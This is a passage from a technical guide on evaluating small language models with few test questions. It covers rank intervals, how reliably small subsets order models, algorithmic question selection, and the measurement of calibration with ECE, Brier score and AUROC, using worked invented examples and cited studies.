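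worst possible rank = number of models − number that are significantly worse

If the tester wants an interval with 95% coverage for one model chosen in advance, Holm's method only has to correct for that model's comparisons with the other four. If all five intervals must be correct together in 95% of samples, the method has to correct for every comparison between models. These intervals are wider, but they remain valid when the tester chooses which model to discuss after seeing the ranking.

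| Invented model | Score (%) | Rank interval for one model chosen in advance | Rank interval for all five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 4 |
| B | 77 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
| C | 75 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
| D | 74 | 2 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
| E | 67 | 5 | 5 |

Xu and colleagues use rank intervals to sort models into groups. They start at the top of the ranking and add models to a group as long as all the intervals in it share at least one rank. In both columns, this puts A, B, C and D in one group and E in another.

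The four models in the top group need not be equally good. In the column for single models, A's interval excludes fourth place because A beats D significantly even after a correction for four comparisons. The rule still groups A and D because both could be second or third. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, call pairs that the data cannot order "statistically unresolved", which is more accurate than "tied".

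The size of a group also depends on how wide the intervals are. On SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues put 13 of 173 models in the leading group with 80% intervals, 24 with 95% intervals and 29 with 99% intervals. The two models tied for the top score each came first in only about 30% of the resampled rankings, and the third-placed model came first in 26%.

The precision of a ranking depends on what counts as one observation. Neuhof and Benjamini applied their method to 15 models' answers to MMLU, using 100 questions from each of 57 subjects and 100 versions of the prompt. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, each model had a rank interval of exactly one place. This precision is misleading because the same questions appear 100 times and the calculation doesn't allow for new questions or subjects. When they treated the 57 subjects as the observations, the intervals overlapped,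 and any of three models could have been fourth. The intervals in the first analysis also overlapped when they ignored gaps of less than 2 points, so some of its certainty was about trivial differences.

Neuhof and Benjamini's results for single subjects are closer to those of a small test, since each subject has about as many questions. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), they found that the 15 models were statistically indistinguishable in abstract algebra but formed distinct groups in high school macroeconomics. In the other paper, they classed 27 of the 57 subjects as uninformative because 14 or all 15 models could have been in the top three.

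The ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the questions and records how each model's rank varies, gives poor rank intervals when models are equally good. In the simulations in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time when there were ties, compared with 98% for the intervals based on Holm's method.

### How often a small subset gets the order right

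A tester who wants to pick the better model may need only the right order, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) measured how often small subsets of questions rank models correctly. They used stored answers from up to 470 models on a public leaderboard, with 0.5 to 141 billion parameters. The four benchmarks were MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks.

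They split each benchmark in half at random and chose subsets of 10 to 1,000 questions from one half, or at most 200 for GPQA, which is small. In most experiments, that half also served as the full benchmark, which for MMLU-Pro means about 6,000 questions. They sorted pairs of models by the gap between their full-benchmark accuracies, in steps of half a point, and counted how often the subset ranked the better model higher. They repeated this 50 times with different splits and sets of models.

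The minimum detectable accuracy difference, derived from these counts, is the smallest gap on the full benchmark at which a subset orders the models correctly at least 80% of the time. It was 20 points with 10 random MMLU questions and 2 points with 500. On MMLU-Pro, it was 6.6 points with 50 random questions and 4.4 points with 100.

The study's most relevant comparison for small models tests 32 instruction-tuned models, each with 8 billion parameters, on MMLU-Pro. Most scored between 27% and 40%, so many pairs were close. With 25 questions, every method of choosing the subset had a minimum detectable difference of at least 5 points, and 51% of the pairs were within 5 points. With 1,000 questions, the minimum detectable difference was 2 points for most methods, and 21% of the pairs were within 2 points.

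Yauney and colleagues say that the order of these pairs is not likely to be preserved, but their standard is that a subset must order a pair correctly 80% of the time. A subset that does so 75% of the time fails this standard but is still much better than guessing. The share of pairs that fail also depends on which models are compared. When the researchers chose 100 questions from each subject separately and tested the ordering on the unused half, a third of the pairs between models of 6 to 8 billion parameters were too close to order reliably, compared with only 6.9% of the pairs that matched a small model with one of about 70 billion parameters.

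MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, not reading comprehension, so these percentages won't carry over exactly. Marks vary less from question to question for a model that scores around 80% on a reading test than for one that scores 35%, so two models a given distance apart are easier to rank. But good small models often score within a few points of each other on easy English reading tests, so a larger share of the pairs may be close.

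### Right order or significant difference

Ranking two models correctly 80% of the time requires a much smaller true gap than getting a significant result 80% of the time. A sample ranks them correctly whenever the better model scores higher, which happens 80% of the time if the true gap is 0.84 standard errors. Getting a significant result 80% of the time requires a true gap of 2.80 standard errors, as explained earlier.

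With the paired standard error of 2.37 points from the invented example, a true 3-point gap is 1.26 standard errors. The better model scores higher in about 90% of samples, but the difference is significant at the 0.05 level in only about 24%. In most samples, then, the tester ranks the two models correctly but the difference is not significant.

| True gap (points) | Right order with 300 questions (%) | Significant with 300 questions (%) | Questions needed for the right order 80% of the time |
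|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 7 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 80 | 13 | 300 |
| 3 | 90 | 24 | 133 |
| 5 | 98 | 56 | 48 |
| 10 | almost 100 | 99 | 12 |

Whatever the gap between two models, finding a significant difference 80% of the time takes about 11 times as many questions as ranking them correctly 80% of the time, because (2.80/0.84)² is about 11. The same arithmetic roughly reproduces the results of Yauney and colleagues. If a typical model scores 35% on MMLU-Pro, and the difference between two models' marks on a question has about the same variance as one model's marks, the smallest gap that can be ranked correctly 80% of the time is predicted to be 5.7 points with 50 random questions and 4.0 with 100. Yauney and colleagues measured 6.6 and 4.4.

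The right standard of evidence depends on how the tester will use the result. A tester who must choose between two models now, as with A and B, should take the one with the higher score if they have no other reason to prefer either and can switch later. On average, this choice loses little accuracy. If the true gap is 3 points, the tester picks the worse model about 10% of the time, for an average loss of 0.3 points. The average loss is largest, at 0.4 points, when the true gap is about 1.8 points. Waiting for a significant difference wouldn't help, since the tester would have to use one of the models in the meantime.

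Requiring a statistically significant lead makes sense for decisions that are expensive to reverse, as well as for published claims. If the law firm already uses B and would have to rebuild its software to switch to A, a lead that could easily be due to chance is a poor reason to switch. Even a significant lead might be too small to justify the cost.

Picking the best of several models is harder than picking the better of two. If one of five hypothetical models is 3 points better than the other four, which are equal, it gets the top score in about 75% of samples, compared with 90% when it is tested against only one of them. A tester can keep every model in the leading group instead of only the top scorer, then either choose among them by price, speed or licence, or test only those models on more questions.

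### How a high rank correlation hides close pairs

Studies of small question samples often report a single rank correlation, usually Kendall's tau, between model rankings on the sample and on the full benchmark. Tau can be high just because most of the models are far apart in score, as in the paraphrase study described earlier.

Suppose that 20 invented models form ten couples. The two models in each couple are almost equal, and the couples are far apart. A question sample orders all the couples correctly but does no better than a coin toss within each one, so it typically gets five couples the wrong way round. The 20 models make 190 pairs, and tau is

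1 − 2 × 5/190 = 0.95

A value of 0.95 doesn't help anyone choose between the two models in a pair, although a reader would take it as a sign of an excellent test.

Yauney and colleagues found the same problem in real data. Subsets of 10 questions picked by the Anchor Points method had a tau of 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard and 0.43 on GPQA, yet the minimum detectable difference was 6 points on both. The models' scores ranged from 25% to 75% on BIG-Bench Hard but only from 21% to 45% on GPQA, which would explain why tau was higher on BIG-Bench Hard.

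The spread of scores also explains why the top of a ranking can look stable while the middle keeps changing. Among the 32 models with 8 billion parameters, the best scored more than 5 points above two thirds of the others, while a model in the middle scored more than 5 points above or below only one third of them.

### Subsets chosen by an algorithm

Some questions are more informative about a model than others, so a well-chosen subset might rank models more accurately than a random one of the same size. Methods for choosing such subsets start with other models' answers to every question in the benchmark. *Anchor Points* (2023) recommends using at least ten of these source models.

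Anchor Points groups questions on which the source models' confidence in the right answer rises and falls in the same way. It picks the most central question in each group and weights it by the group's size, so one question from a group of 40 counts for all 40. The 2024 method tinyBenchmarks first uses item response theory to describe each question by its difficulty and the abilities it depends on. It then groups questions with similar descriptions and picks the one nearest the centre of each group.

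These methods clearly help when the subset is tiny. With 10 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, the minimum detectable difference was 6 points for Anchor Points and about 15 or more for the other methods, including random choice. The advantage shrinks quickly as the subset grows. Yauney and colleagues give these figures for MMLU-Pro:

| Questions | Random choice (points) | Anchor Points (points) | tinyBenchmarks (points) |
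|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.6 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

At around 250 questions, random choice was competitive with all the algorithms on the three larger benchmarks. One reason is that a random sample of that size already contains a good mixture of questions, so careful selection can improve it less. Another is that the groups can become uneven in size. When Anchor Points chose 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, 47% of its groups contained a single question, and the largest tenth of the groups held half the benchmark. The 100 questions that represent those large groups therefore carry half the weight. By a rough calculation, such a weighted average is no steadier than a plain average of about 360 questions.

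Random choice does well with even smaller samples when the goal is to estimate a model's score rather than its rank. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 44 text benchmarks. With a tenth of the questions, the estimated scores differed from the full-benchmark scores by an average of 3.2 points for random choice, 3.3 for tinyBenchmarks and 6.8 for Anchor Points. Anchor Points can still rank models better despite its larger errors, because if a subset makes every model look 5 points too good, their order doesn't change. Yauney and colleagues saw this pattern with 100 MMLU-Pro questions, where Anchor Points had larger score errors than random choice but ordered close models better.

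A random subset of questions is occasionally unusually easy or hard. Because models resemble each other, such a subset shifts all their scores in the same direction, so testing more models doesn't average the error away. Ling and colleagues reduce this error by running a few models that are inexpensive to run on a larger pool of questions, drawing many random subsets, and keeping the one where those models' scores are closest to their scores on the pool. This lowered the average error on the text benchmarks from 3.5 to 2.9 points across six subset sizes.

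Newer methods also use the source models to learn how a new model's marks on the subset predict its full score, instead of just averaging those marks. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) chooses questions that are informative about the overall score but overlap little with each other, then fits a regression. With 30 or more source models, this gave smaller errors and better rankings than random choice or the older methods.

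The prediction depends on new models behaving like the source models. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. Taking a random sample of questions and fitting a regression beat most of the other methods. But predictions were markedly less accurate when the new models were stronger than the source models, and few methods then did better than a simple average. Testers often face this situation because they want to know whether a new release is better than all earlier models.

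For small models on reading comprehension, choosing questions with an algorithm rarely saves enough to justify the effort. The algorithm needs ten or more models' answers to the whole benchmark before it can choose questions, and running another small model on all 4,934 RACE test questions costs well under a dollar. A law firm with 300 questions about its own contracts has no such answers, and it can ask each model all 300.

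## Measuring calibration with a few hundred questions

The user of a small model can't learn from its accuracy which answers to distrust. A law firm might accept every answer with a model confidence above 0.9 and have its staff check the rest, which is sensible only if more than 90% of the accepted answers are right. Testing this takes more questions than measuring accuracy does, and the most popular measure of calibration, expected calibration error (ECE), is misleading in small samples.

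### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Calibration, the match between model confidence and the share of right answers at each level, differs both from accuracy and from discrimination, the ability to give right answers a higher model confidence than wrong ones. Three invented models, each answering 300 questions, show how the properties come apart:

| Invented model | Model confidence | Accuracy (%) | Calibrated | Discriminates |
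|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.80 on every answer | 80 | yes | no |
| G | 0.99 on its 240 right answers, 0.95 on its 60 wrong ones | 80 | no | perfectly |
| H | 0.30 on every answer | 30 | yes | no |

Model F's confidence figures match its average accuracy but can't help anyone decide which answers to check. *CALIBER* (2026) warns about this case, in which a model looks well calibrated by repeating its average accuracy. Model G is badly calibrated, since its answers at 0.95 are never right, yet a user who knew this could catch every error by checking the answers below 0.97.

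### Sources of model confidence

A tester has to get a number from the model before measuring anything, and there are four common ways to do so.

For multiple-choice questions, the probabilities a model assigns to the answer letters are the measure of confidence that takes the least extra computation, because the model computes them anyway. They depend on the temperature, which the tester should report.

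If the model reasons before answering, the probability of the final letter is less informative, because a wrong chain of reasoning can make a wrong letter almost certain. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) compares the probability of the answer with an average over every token in the reply. One such average is the geometric mean, (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_m)^(1/m), which is 0.69 for three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. On mathematics questions, averages over the whole reply had a lower ECE than averages over the answer tokens for every model and dataset, though some of the intervals overlapped.

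**A stated percentage** requires no access to the model's probabilities. The tester asks the model how likely its answer is to be right, from 0 to 100. Asking before the model attempts a task measures whether it can predict its own performance, while asking afterwards measures whether it can judge a particular answer. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked for a probability of success before each task and averaged five replies. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that stated percentages tend to be too high, especially in instruction-tuned models.

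The tester can also show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true or false. Model confidence is then

P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

where p is the next-token probability. As with answer letters, the division hides cases in which the model gave both words almost no probability. The check normally means processing the question and reply a second time. Ma and colleagues instead added it to the end of the original reply, which cut the extra processing by 88% with similar calibration.

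The fourth source is agreement among repeated answers. The tester samples several answers and takes the share that match the most common one as the model's confidence, so 8 matching answers out of 10 give 0.8. For one-letter answers without reasoning, this share is a noisy estimate of the letter probability and takes extra computation. If that probability is 0.83, the share in ten samples has a standard error of 0.12. Agreement is more useful when the model reasons first or when a provider hides the probabilities. With ten samples and four options, at least three answers must match, so the measured confidence cannot fall below 0.3 even when the model is guessing.

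These sources can give different numbers for the same answer, so a calibration result applies to a particular combination of model, source, prompt and temperature. Small tests rarely show which source is best. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three of them on 50 GPQA questions. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated percentages and 0.19 for P(True), but a correlation from 50 questions has a standard error of about 0.14. On competition mathematics problems, the program could extract a stated percentage in only 3 of 50 cases.

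### The measures, worked through for model A

Suppose that model A states one of four percentages with each of its 300 answers. In this invented breakdown, its 240 right answers are distributed as follows:

| Model confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy (%) | Model confidence minus accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 150 | 135 | 90 | +5 |
| 0.85 | 80 | 60 | 75 | +10 |
| 0.70 | 40 | 27 | 67.5 | +2.5 |
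| 0.50 | 30 | 18 | 60 | −10 |
| All (mean 0.845) | 300 | 240 | 80 | +4.5 |

A reliability diagram plots these rows as points, with the model's confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Three of A's points are below the diagonal, which means overconfidence, and the point at 0.50 is above it. Letter probabilities differ from answer to answer, so a tester who uses them must first sort the answers into groups, often called bins, and then plot each group's average confidence and accuracy.

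The simplest measure, in the bottom row, is mean model confidence minus accuracy. For A, this is 84.5% − 80% = +4.5 points, so A is overconfident on average. With this measure, however, overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others.

ECE prevents this cancellation by ignoring the sign of each group's gap. With n_b answers in group b and n in all,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − mean model confidence_b|

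For A, this is 0.5 × 5 + 0.267 × 10 + 0.133 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.5 points. ECE is never smaller than the size of the overall difference, here 4.5 points.

The Brier score needs no groups. If c_i is the model confidence of answer i, and s_i is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

Brier score = (1/n) Σ_i (c_i − s_i)²

Lower scores are better. A right answer given with 0.95 confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.9025. A's score is 0.153. A model that gave every answer 0.80 confidence, as F does, would score 0.160.

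The Brier score combines calibration with discrimination, so a low score alone doesn't show that a model is well calibrated. Replacing the stated percentage in each of A's four groups with the group's real accuracy would lower A's score from 0.153 to 0.148, so only 0.005 of the score is due to poor calibration. The other 0.148 reflects how uncertain the tester would still be about whether each answer is correct after learning its group.

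AUROC measures discrimination alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher model confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = (pairs with the right answer higher + ½ × ties) / (right answers × wrong answers)

Model A's answers form 240 × 60 = 14,400 such pairs. The wins plus half the ties come to 9,795, so AUROC is 9,795 / 14,400 = 0.68. A value of 0.5 means the model's confidence doesn't distinguish right from wrong answers, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. F scores 0.5 and G scores 1.

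Calibration can change a lot while discrimination barely changes. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested models that answer questions about another model's internal workings. For one of them, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 lowered the ECE from 17.7 to 5.4 points but raised the AUROC only from 0.72 to 0.75.

### The ECE of a perfectly calibrated model

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 300 questions, all with confidence near 80%, and the tester divides the answers into ten groups of 30. Each group's accuracy has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/30), or 7.3 points, so it will usually be several points above or below 80%. ECE averages the sizes of these gaps regardless of direction, so they don't cancel. A normally distributed estimate is on average 0.80 standard errors from its true value, so the model will have an average ECE of about 5.8 points,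 although its true calibration error is zero. With 10,000 questions, each group has 1,000 answers and the average ECE falls to about 1 point.

Chance inflates ECE most when the true calibration error is small. The next table uses the same ten groups and 80% accuracy, but for a model that is overconfident by the same amount in every group.

| True gap (points) | Average ECE, 300 questions | Average ECE, 10,000 questions |
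|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 10.6 | 10.0 |

With 300 questions, we can't use expected calibration error (ECE) to distinguish a perfectly calibrated model from one that is off by 2 points. A perfectly calibrated model's ECE varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points and exceeds 8 points in about one sample in twenty.

Real answers show the same pattern. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) drew 100 random subsets at each of five sizes from 771 questions about gender bias and computed an 8-billion-parameter model's ECE on each subset. The average ECE fell from 26.3 points with 50 questions to 25.2 with 100 and 24.0 with 500. The bias was small because the model was badly calibrated. The standard deviation fell from 3.8 points with 50 questions to 0.8 with 500, but the 0.8 understates how much independent samples would vary, because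 any two subsets of 500 out of 771 share many questions.

### Why ECEs from different studies are hard to compare

For K equal groups, the average ECE of a perfectly calibrated model with confidences near p is roughly

0.80 × √(K × p(1 − p)/n)

More groups mean fewer answers in each and therefore more noise. With 300 questions and p = 0.8, a perfectly calibrated model would show an average calibration error of 4.1 points with five groups, 5.8 with ten and 8.2 with twenty. The same model would show about 7.8 points in a study with 250 questions and 15 groups, and about 1.4 in a study with 5,000 questions and ten groups. A reader comparing the two studies might wrongly conclude that the model's calibration had improved.

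ECE can shift even more in small examples. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, calculates an ECE of 10.4 points for nine answers in five groups. Splitting each group in half raises the ECE to 17.6 points.

The spread of the confidences also affects the average ECE, because p(1 − p) is largest at one half and zero at 1. Suppose a calibrated model gives half its answers a confidence of 0.6 and the other half 1.0. Its accuracy is again 80%, but the answers at 1.0 are always right and add no noise. With ten equal groups of 30, its average ECE is 3.6 points instead of 5.8. A model that uses more extreme confidences can get a lower ECE in a small test without being better calibrated.

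Differences in accuracy also complicate the comparison. If two models assign 100% confidence to every answer, the one that is right 80% of the time has an ECE of 20 points and the one that is right 77% of the time has an ECE of 23. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that such a difference reflects accuracy, not better use of model confidence. Across 40 pairwise model comparisons, larger accuracy gaps went with larger ECE gaps in the opposite direction (correlation −0.67).

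One of their remedies is to compare calibration only on questions that both models got right or both got wrong, which leaves 249 of the 300 questions for models A and B. Another is to reweight one model's answers to match the other's accuracy. To match B, each of A's right answers gets a weight of 0.77/0.80 and each wrong one gets 0.23/0.20. With such controls, the model that originally had the better ECE or Brier score often had the worse one.

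These controls address a narrower question than the usual one. A user who relies on the stated confidence is better off with the model whose answers at 1.0 are right more often, whatever the reason. Selecting questions by outcome can also make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. A's accuracy is 84.3% on the 249 shared questions, so if it had given 0.80 to all 300 answers, it would appear underconfident by 4.3 points on the shared ones.

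### Simulations and the limits of estimation

Measuring the bias of ECE requires the true calibration error, which cannot be known from real data. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) therefore used simulated data in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They fitted smooth curves to the confidences and accuracies of ten image classifiers, generated new answers from the curves, and compared the ECE estimates with the true error. Their version of ECE squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them and then takes the square root, which gives large gaps more weight.

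The usual estimate of calibration error, which sorts answers into 15 confidence groups of equal width, was biased, and the bias grew as the true error approached zero. Roelofs and colleagues also simulated tests for miscalibration with a 5% false-alarm rate. The tests needed more than 10,000 answers to detect a true error of 2 points. With fewer than 500 answers, they reliably detected only errors above 10 points. These limits should hold roughly for a reading test, because the simulated confidences were spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes the right-or-wrong scores about as noisy as they are at 80% accuracy.

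Grouping can also make the ECE too low, because overconfident answers can offset underconfident ones in the same group. Model G's true calibration error is 19.8 points, but its ECE with ten equal-width groups is 18.2, because all its answers fall into the group between 0.9 and 1.0. Using more groups reduces this error but adds noise. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived upper bounds for both errors, assuming that accuracy changes smoothly with model confidence. With K groups and n questions, the bound on the error from offsetting answers is proportional to 1/K, and the bound on the noise is proportional to √(K/n).

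The best number of groups then grows with the cube root of n, which is about 7 for 300 questions and 22 for 10,000, though the constant to multiply it by is unknown from the theory. Even with the best number of groups, the bound on the total error shrinks only with the cube root of n, so halving it takes eight times as many questions, while halving the error in accuracy takes four times as many. These are worst-case bounds. For 300 questions in ten groups of equal width, the bound on the noise is over 21 points, far more than the 5.8 calculated above.

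Without an assumption about smoothness, no number of questions is enough to measure calibration reliably. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) states that, for any method of estimating the squared calibration error, some pattern of right and wrong answers makes the average estimate wrong by at least c(1 − c)/2, where c is a value inside the range of the model's confidences. If c is 0.8, the estimate is off by at least 0.08, however large the sample.

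For example, imagine a model whose answers at confidence 0.8001 are always right, those at 0.8002 always wrong, and so on without a pattern, with 80% right overall. Its squared calibration error is 0.16. But no two answers in the sample have the same confidence, so the data look just like those of a perfectly calibrated model, whose error is zero. Any estimate is therefore off by at least 0.08 for one of the two models. Real models are unlikely to behave like this, and the problem disappears if a model states only a few round percentages, because many answers then share each value.

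Guaranteed bounds on calibration error require a lot of data, even under mild assumptions. In *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025) add a little random noise to the confidences so that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence. Their method needs about 10 million answers to bound the calibration error to within 1 or 2 points. Ordinary ECE did very well on three of their four simulated examples, but on the fourth its error stayed large however much data they added. A tester who uses ECE with 300 questions has to assume that the model does not resemble the fourth example.

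### Remedies for the bias

**Equal-sized groups** gave less biased estimates of calibration error than groups of equal width in simulations by Roelofs and colleagues. Image classifiers give most answers very high confidence, so the lower equal-width groups contain few answers and their measured accuracy is mostly noise. Small language models' confidences are often skewed the same way. Equal-width groups can give less noisy estimates when confidences are bunched in the middle of one group. If all 300 confidences lie just above 0.80, they form a single group, and the average ECE of a calibrated model is 1.8 points, compared with 5.8 for equal-sized groups. However, a single group tests little more than whether average confidence matches overall accuracy.

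Roelofs and colleagues also propose using the data to choose the number of groups. Their program starts with two equal-sized groups and adds more until accuracy no longer rises from each group to the next, then uses the last number of groups for which it did. This method had the lowest bias in realistic simulations, but a direct correction did better for perfectly calibrated models.

Bias correction is simplest on squared gaps. The program subtracts from each group's squared gap an estimate of the part due to chance, a(1 − a)/(n_b − 1), where a is the group's accuracy. For model A, this lowers the average squared gap from 0.0050 to 0.0025, and its square root, the typical gap, from 7.1 to 5.0 points. The corrected value can be negative when calibration is good, and testers then usually report zero.

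Chatterjee and Barber avoid choosing groups at all. They sort the answers by model confidence and multiply the errors of neighbours:

rankECE = (1/n) Σ_i (s_i − c_i)(s_(i+1) − c_(i+1))

If the model is calibrated, the errors of two neighbours are unrelated and their products average zero. If it is overconfident in some range, neighbours there tend to have errors of the same sign, so the products are positive on average. This average estimates the squared calibration error. In simulations and with four sentiment classifiers, it came closer to the true value than grouped estimates did. It still needs a lot of data. With 300 answers near 80%, the estimate is statistically significant only above about 0.015, which corresponds to a typical gap of 12 points.

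**Smoothed measures** avoid sharp borders between groups. They address a problem with the true calibration error, which can jump when confidences barely change. A model that assigns a confidence of 0.5 to every answer and is right half the time has an error of zero. If it instead assigns 0.501 to its right answers and 0.499 to its wrong ones, the error jumps to almost 50 points. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) proposes measuring how far the confidences would have to move to be perfectly calibrated. In the second case, that distance is 0.001.

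Smooth calibration error approximates this distance. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives it as the largest value of

(1/n) Σ_i (s_i − c_i) w_i

over all weights w_i between −1 and 1 such that no two weights differ by more than the corresponding confidences. Answers with similar confidences must therefore have similar weights, so the measure can't treat each chance error separately. SmoothECE, a related measure, averages each answer with its neighbours. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) used it with a fixed smoothing width of 0.05 to make it comparable with ordinary ECE. Smoothing reduces noise but doesn't remove it. If all 300 confidences are close to 0.8, smooth calibration error is nearly the same as the size of the overall difference, and a calibrated model would average 1.8 points.

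A simulated baseline is the easiest remedy to understand. The tester keeps the model's real confidences, marks each answer right with a probability equal to its confidence, and computes the ECE. Repeating this a thousand times shows the range of ECEs a perfectly calibrated model with these confidences would get. For model A's four groups, the simulated ECEs would average about 3.1 points, and only one in twenty would exceed about 5. A's ECE of 6.5 is therefore good evidence that it is miscalibrated. The method works with any number of groups and any spread of confidences, but it tests only for perfect calibration and doesn't give an interval for the true calibration error. It also assumes independent answers, so if questions share passages, the baseline will be too low.

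Bootstrap intervals are unreliable for ECE, though they are common in published tables. The original sample already contains chance gaps between confidence and accuracy, and resampling adds new ones of about the same size. For a calibrated model tested on ten groups of 30 questions, the average ECE rises from 5.8 points in the original samples to about 8.2 in the resamples, and an interval built from the resamples almost never includes zero.

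Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error*, simulated 1,000 datasets of 100 answers at each of many levels of miscalibration. When miscalibration was near zero, 90% bootstrap intervals contained the true value far less than 90% of the time. Their own interval, which had the right coverage, starts from a bias-corrected estimate and accounts for how that estimate behaves differently when a model is calibrated. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the bootstrap interval of 3.0 to 11.3 points suggests miscalibration, while their interval of 0 to 8.3 points is consistent with perfect calibration.

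The bootstrap is less misleading for the difference between two ECEs measured on the same questions, because much of the bias cancels if the groups and spreads are similar. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) used the bootstrap to compare two ways of calculating model confidence for 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The difference was significant in 11. In the other four, which had only 466 questions each, the difference was in the same direction, but some of the intervals included zero.

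### What 300 questions can support

Measures that are simple averages, or nearly so, have ordinary standard errors. For mean model confidence minus accuracy, the standard error is the standard deviation of c_i − s_i divided by √n, which is 2.2 points for model A. The same formula applied to the squared errors gives the standard error of the Brier score. The standard error of AUROC depends mostly on the number of wrong answers, because there are usually fewer wrong answers than right ones.

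| Measure | Model A | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mean model confidence minus accuracy | +4.5 points | +0.1 to +8.9 |
| Brier score | 0.153 | 0.123 to 0.183 |
| AUROC | 0.68 | 0.61 to 0.75 |

With a small sample, the best thing to measure is the overall difference between average confidence and accuracy. If a model is 80% accurate, 300 questions give about an 80% chance of detecting overconfidence of 6.5 points, and small models are often overconfident by more than that. *Blind Spots* reports this difference and the Brier score, with bootstrap intervals that keep repeated attempts at the same task together. Testers whose questions share passages should likewise resample whole passages.

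Estimating AUROC precisely requires enough wrong answers. A's 60 are enough to show that its model confidence carries some information, but not to distinguish an AUROC of 0.68 from one of 0.72. A model with similar discrimination but 95% accuracy would give only 15 wrong answers in 300, and the standard error of its AUROC would be about 0.07, nearly double A's 0.036.

The Brier score is suitable for comparing two models on the same questions, because the tester can subtract one model's squared error from the other's on each question, as with right-or-wrong marks. The result doesn't show whether a difference comes from calibration, accuracy or discrimination.

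A reliability diagram is useful with three to five groups and an interval for each. The two largest gaps in A's diagram are both 10 points. The gap at 0.85 is about two standard errors from zero, but the gap at 0.50, which is based on 30 answers, is only about one. With ten or fifteen groups, the line would be jagged, and readers might try to explain differences that are just noise.

ECE from 300 questions can reveal serious miscalibration if the tester reports the number of groups and a simulated baseline, but it can't rank models whose ECEs are a few points apart. With ten equal groups, two perfectly calibrated models near 80% accuracy would have ECEs more than 2 points apart in about a third of tests. The tester would need about 2,550 questions to bring the average ECE of such a model below 2 points.

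## Calibration found in small instruction-tuned models

Small instruction-tuned models often give nearly every answer a confidence close to 1, whether the answer is right or wrong. These values are of little use as probabilities, but users can still use the tiny differences between them to decide which answers to check. Most of the evidence comes from questions without a passage.

### Yes-or-no questions about a passage

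Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, measured calibration on BoolQ in five open-weight models, four of them small. They defined a model's confidence as the probability of its chosen answer, after rescaling the probabilities of yes and no to add up to 1. They computed ECE from ten equal-sized groups of answers. The groups' accuracies are consistent with a test on all 3,270 questions normally used for BoolQ evaluation.

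| Model | Error rate on BoolQ (%) | ECE (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 15.6 | 14.9 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16.1 | 15.4 | 0.79 |
| GLM-4 9B | 11.7 | 3.7 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13.5 | 12.9 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3 30B | 10.9 | 10.0 | 0.78 |

The same study used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-text answers, and gave the models up to five retrieved documents per question. It measured confidence with a yes-or-no version of P(True). Qwen3 4B answered 72.7% correctly with an ECE of 15.8 points, and the other small models had ECEs of 14.8 to 24.4 points. The documents don't always contain the answer, so the results partly reflect what the models already know.

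The study provides very little evidence for choosing between Llama, Qwen and Mistral. It includes one small Qwen model and no Llama or Mistral, and it doesn't use RACE, CosmosQA, Belebele or SQuAD. The BoolQ results of Wang, Shi and colleagues don't make up for this, because they come from models trained further on the task.

### When ECE repeats the error rate

For four of the five models, the ECE on BoolQ is within a point of the error rate. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 1 has an ECE equal to its error rate, so for these four the ECE gives no information beyond the accuracy. GLM-4's ECE is a third of its error rate, so a small instruction-tuned model can be better calibrated than the other four.

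The ten groups for Qwen3 4B show how concentrated its confidence is:

| Tenth of answers, from least to most confident | Mean model confidence | Accuracy (%) |
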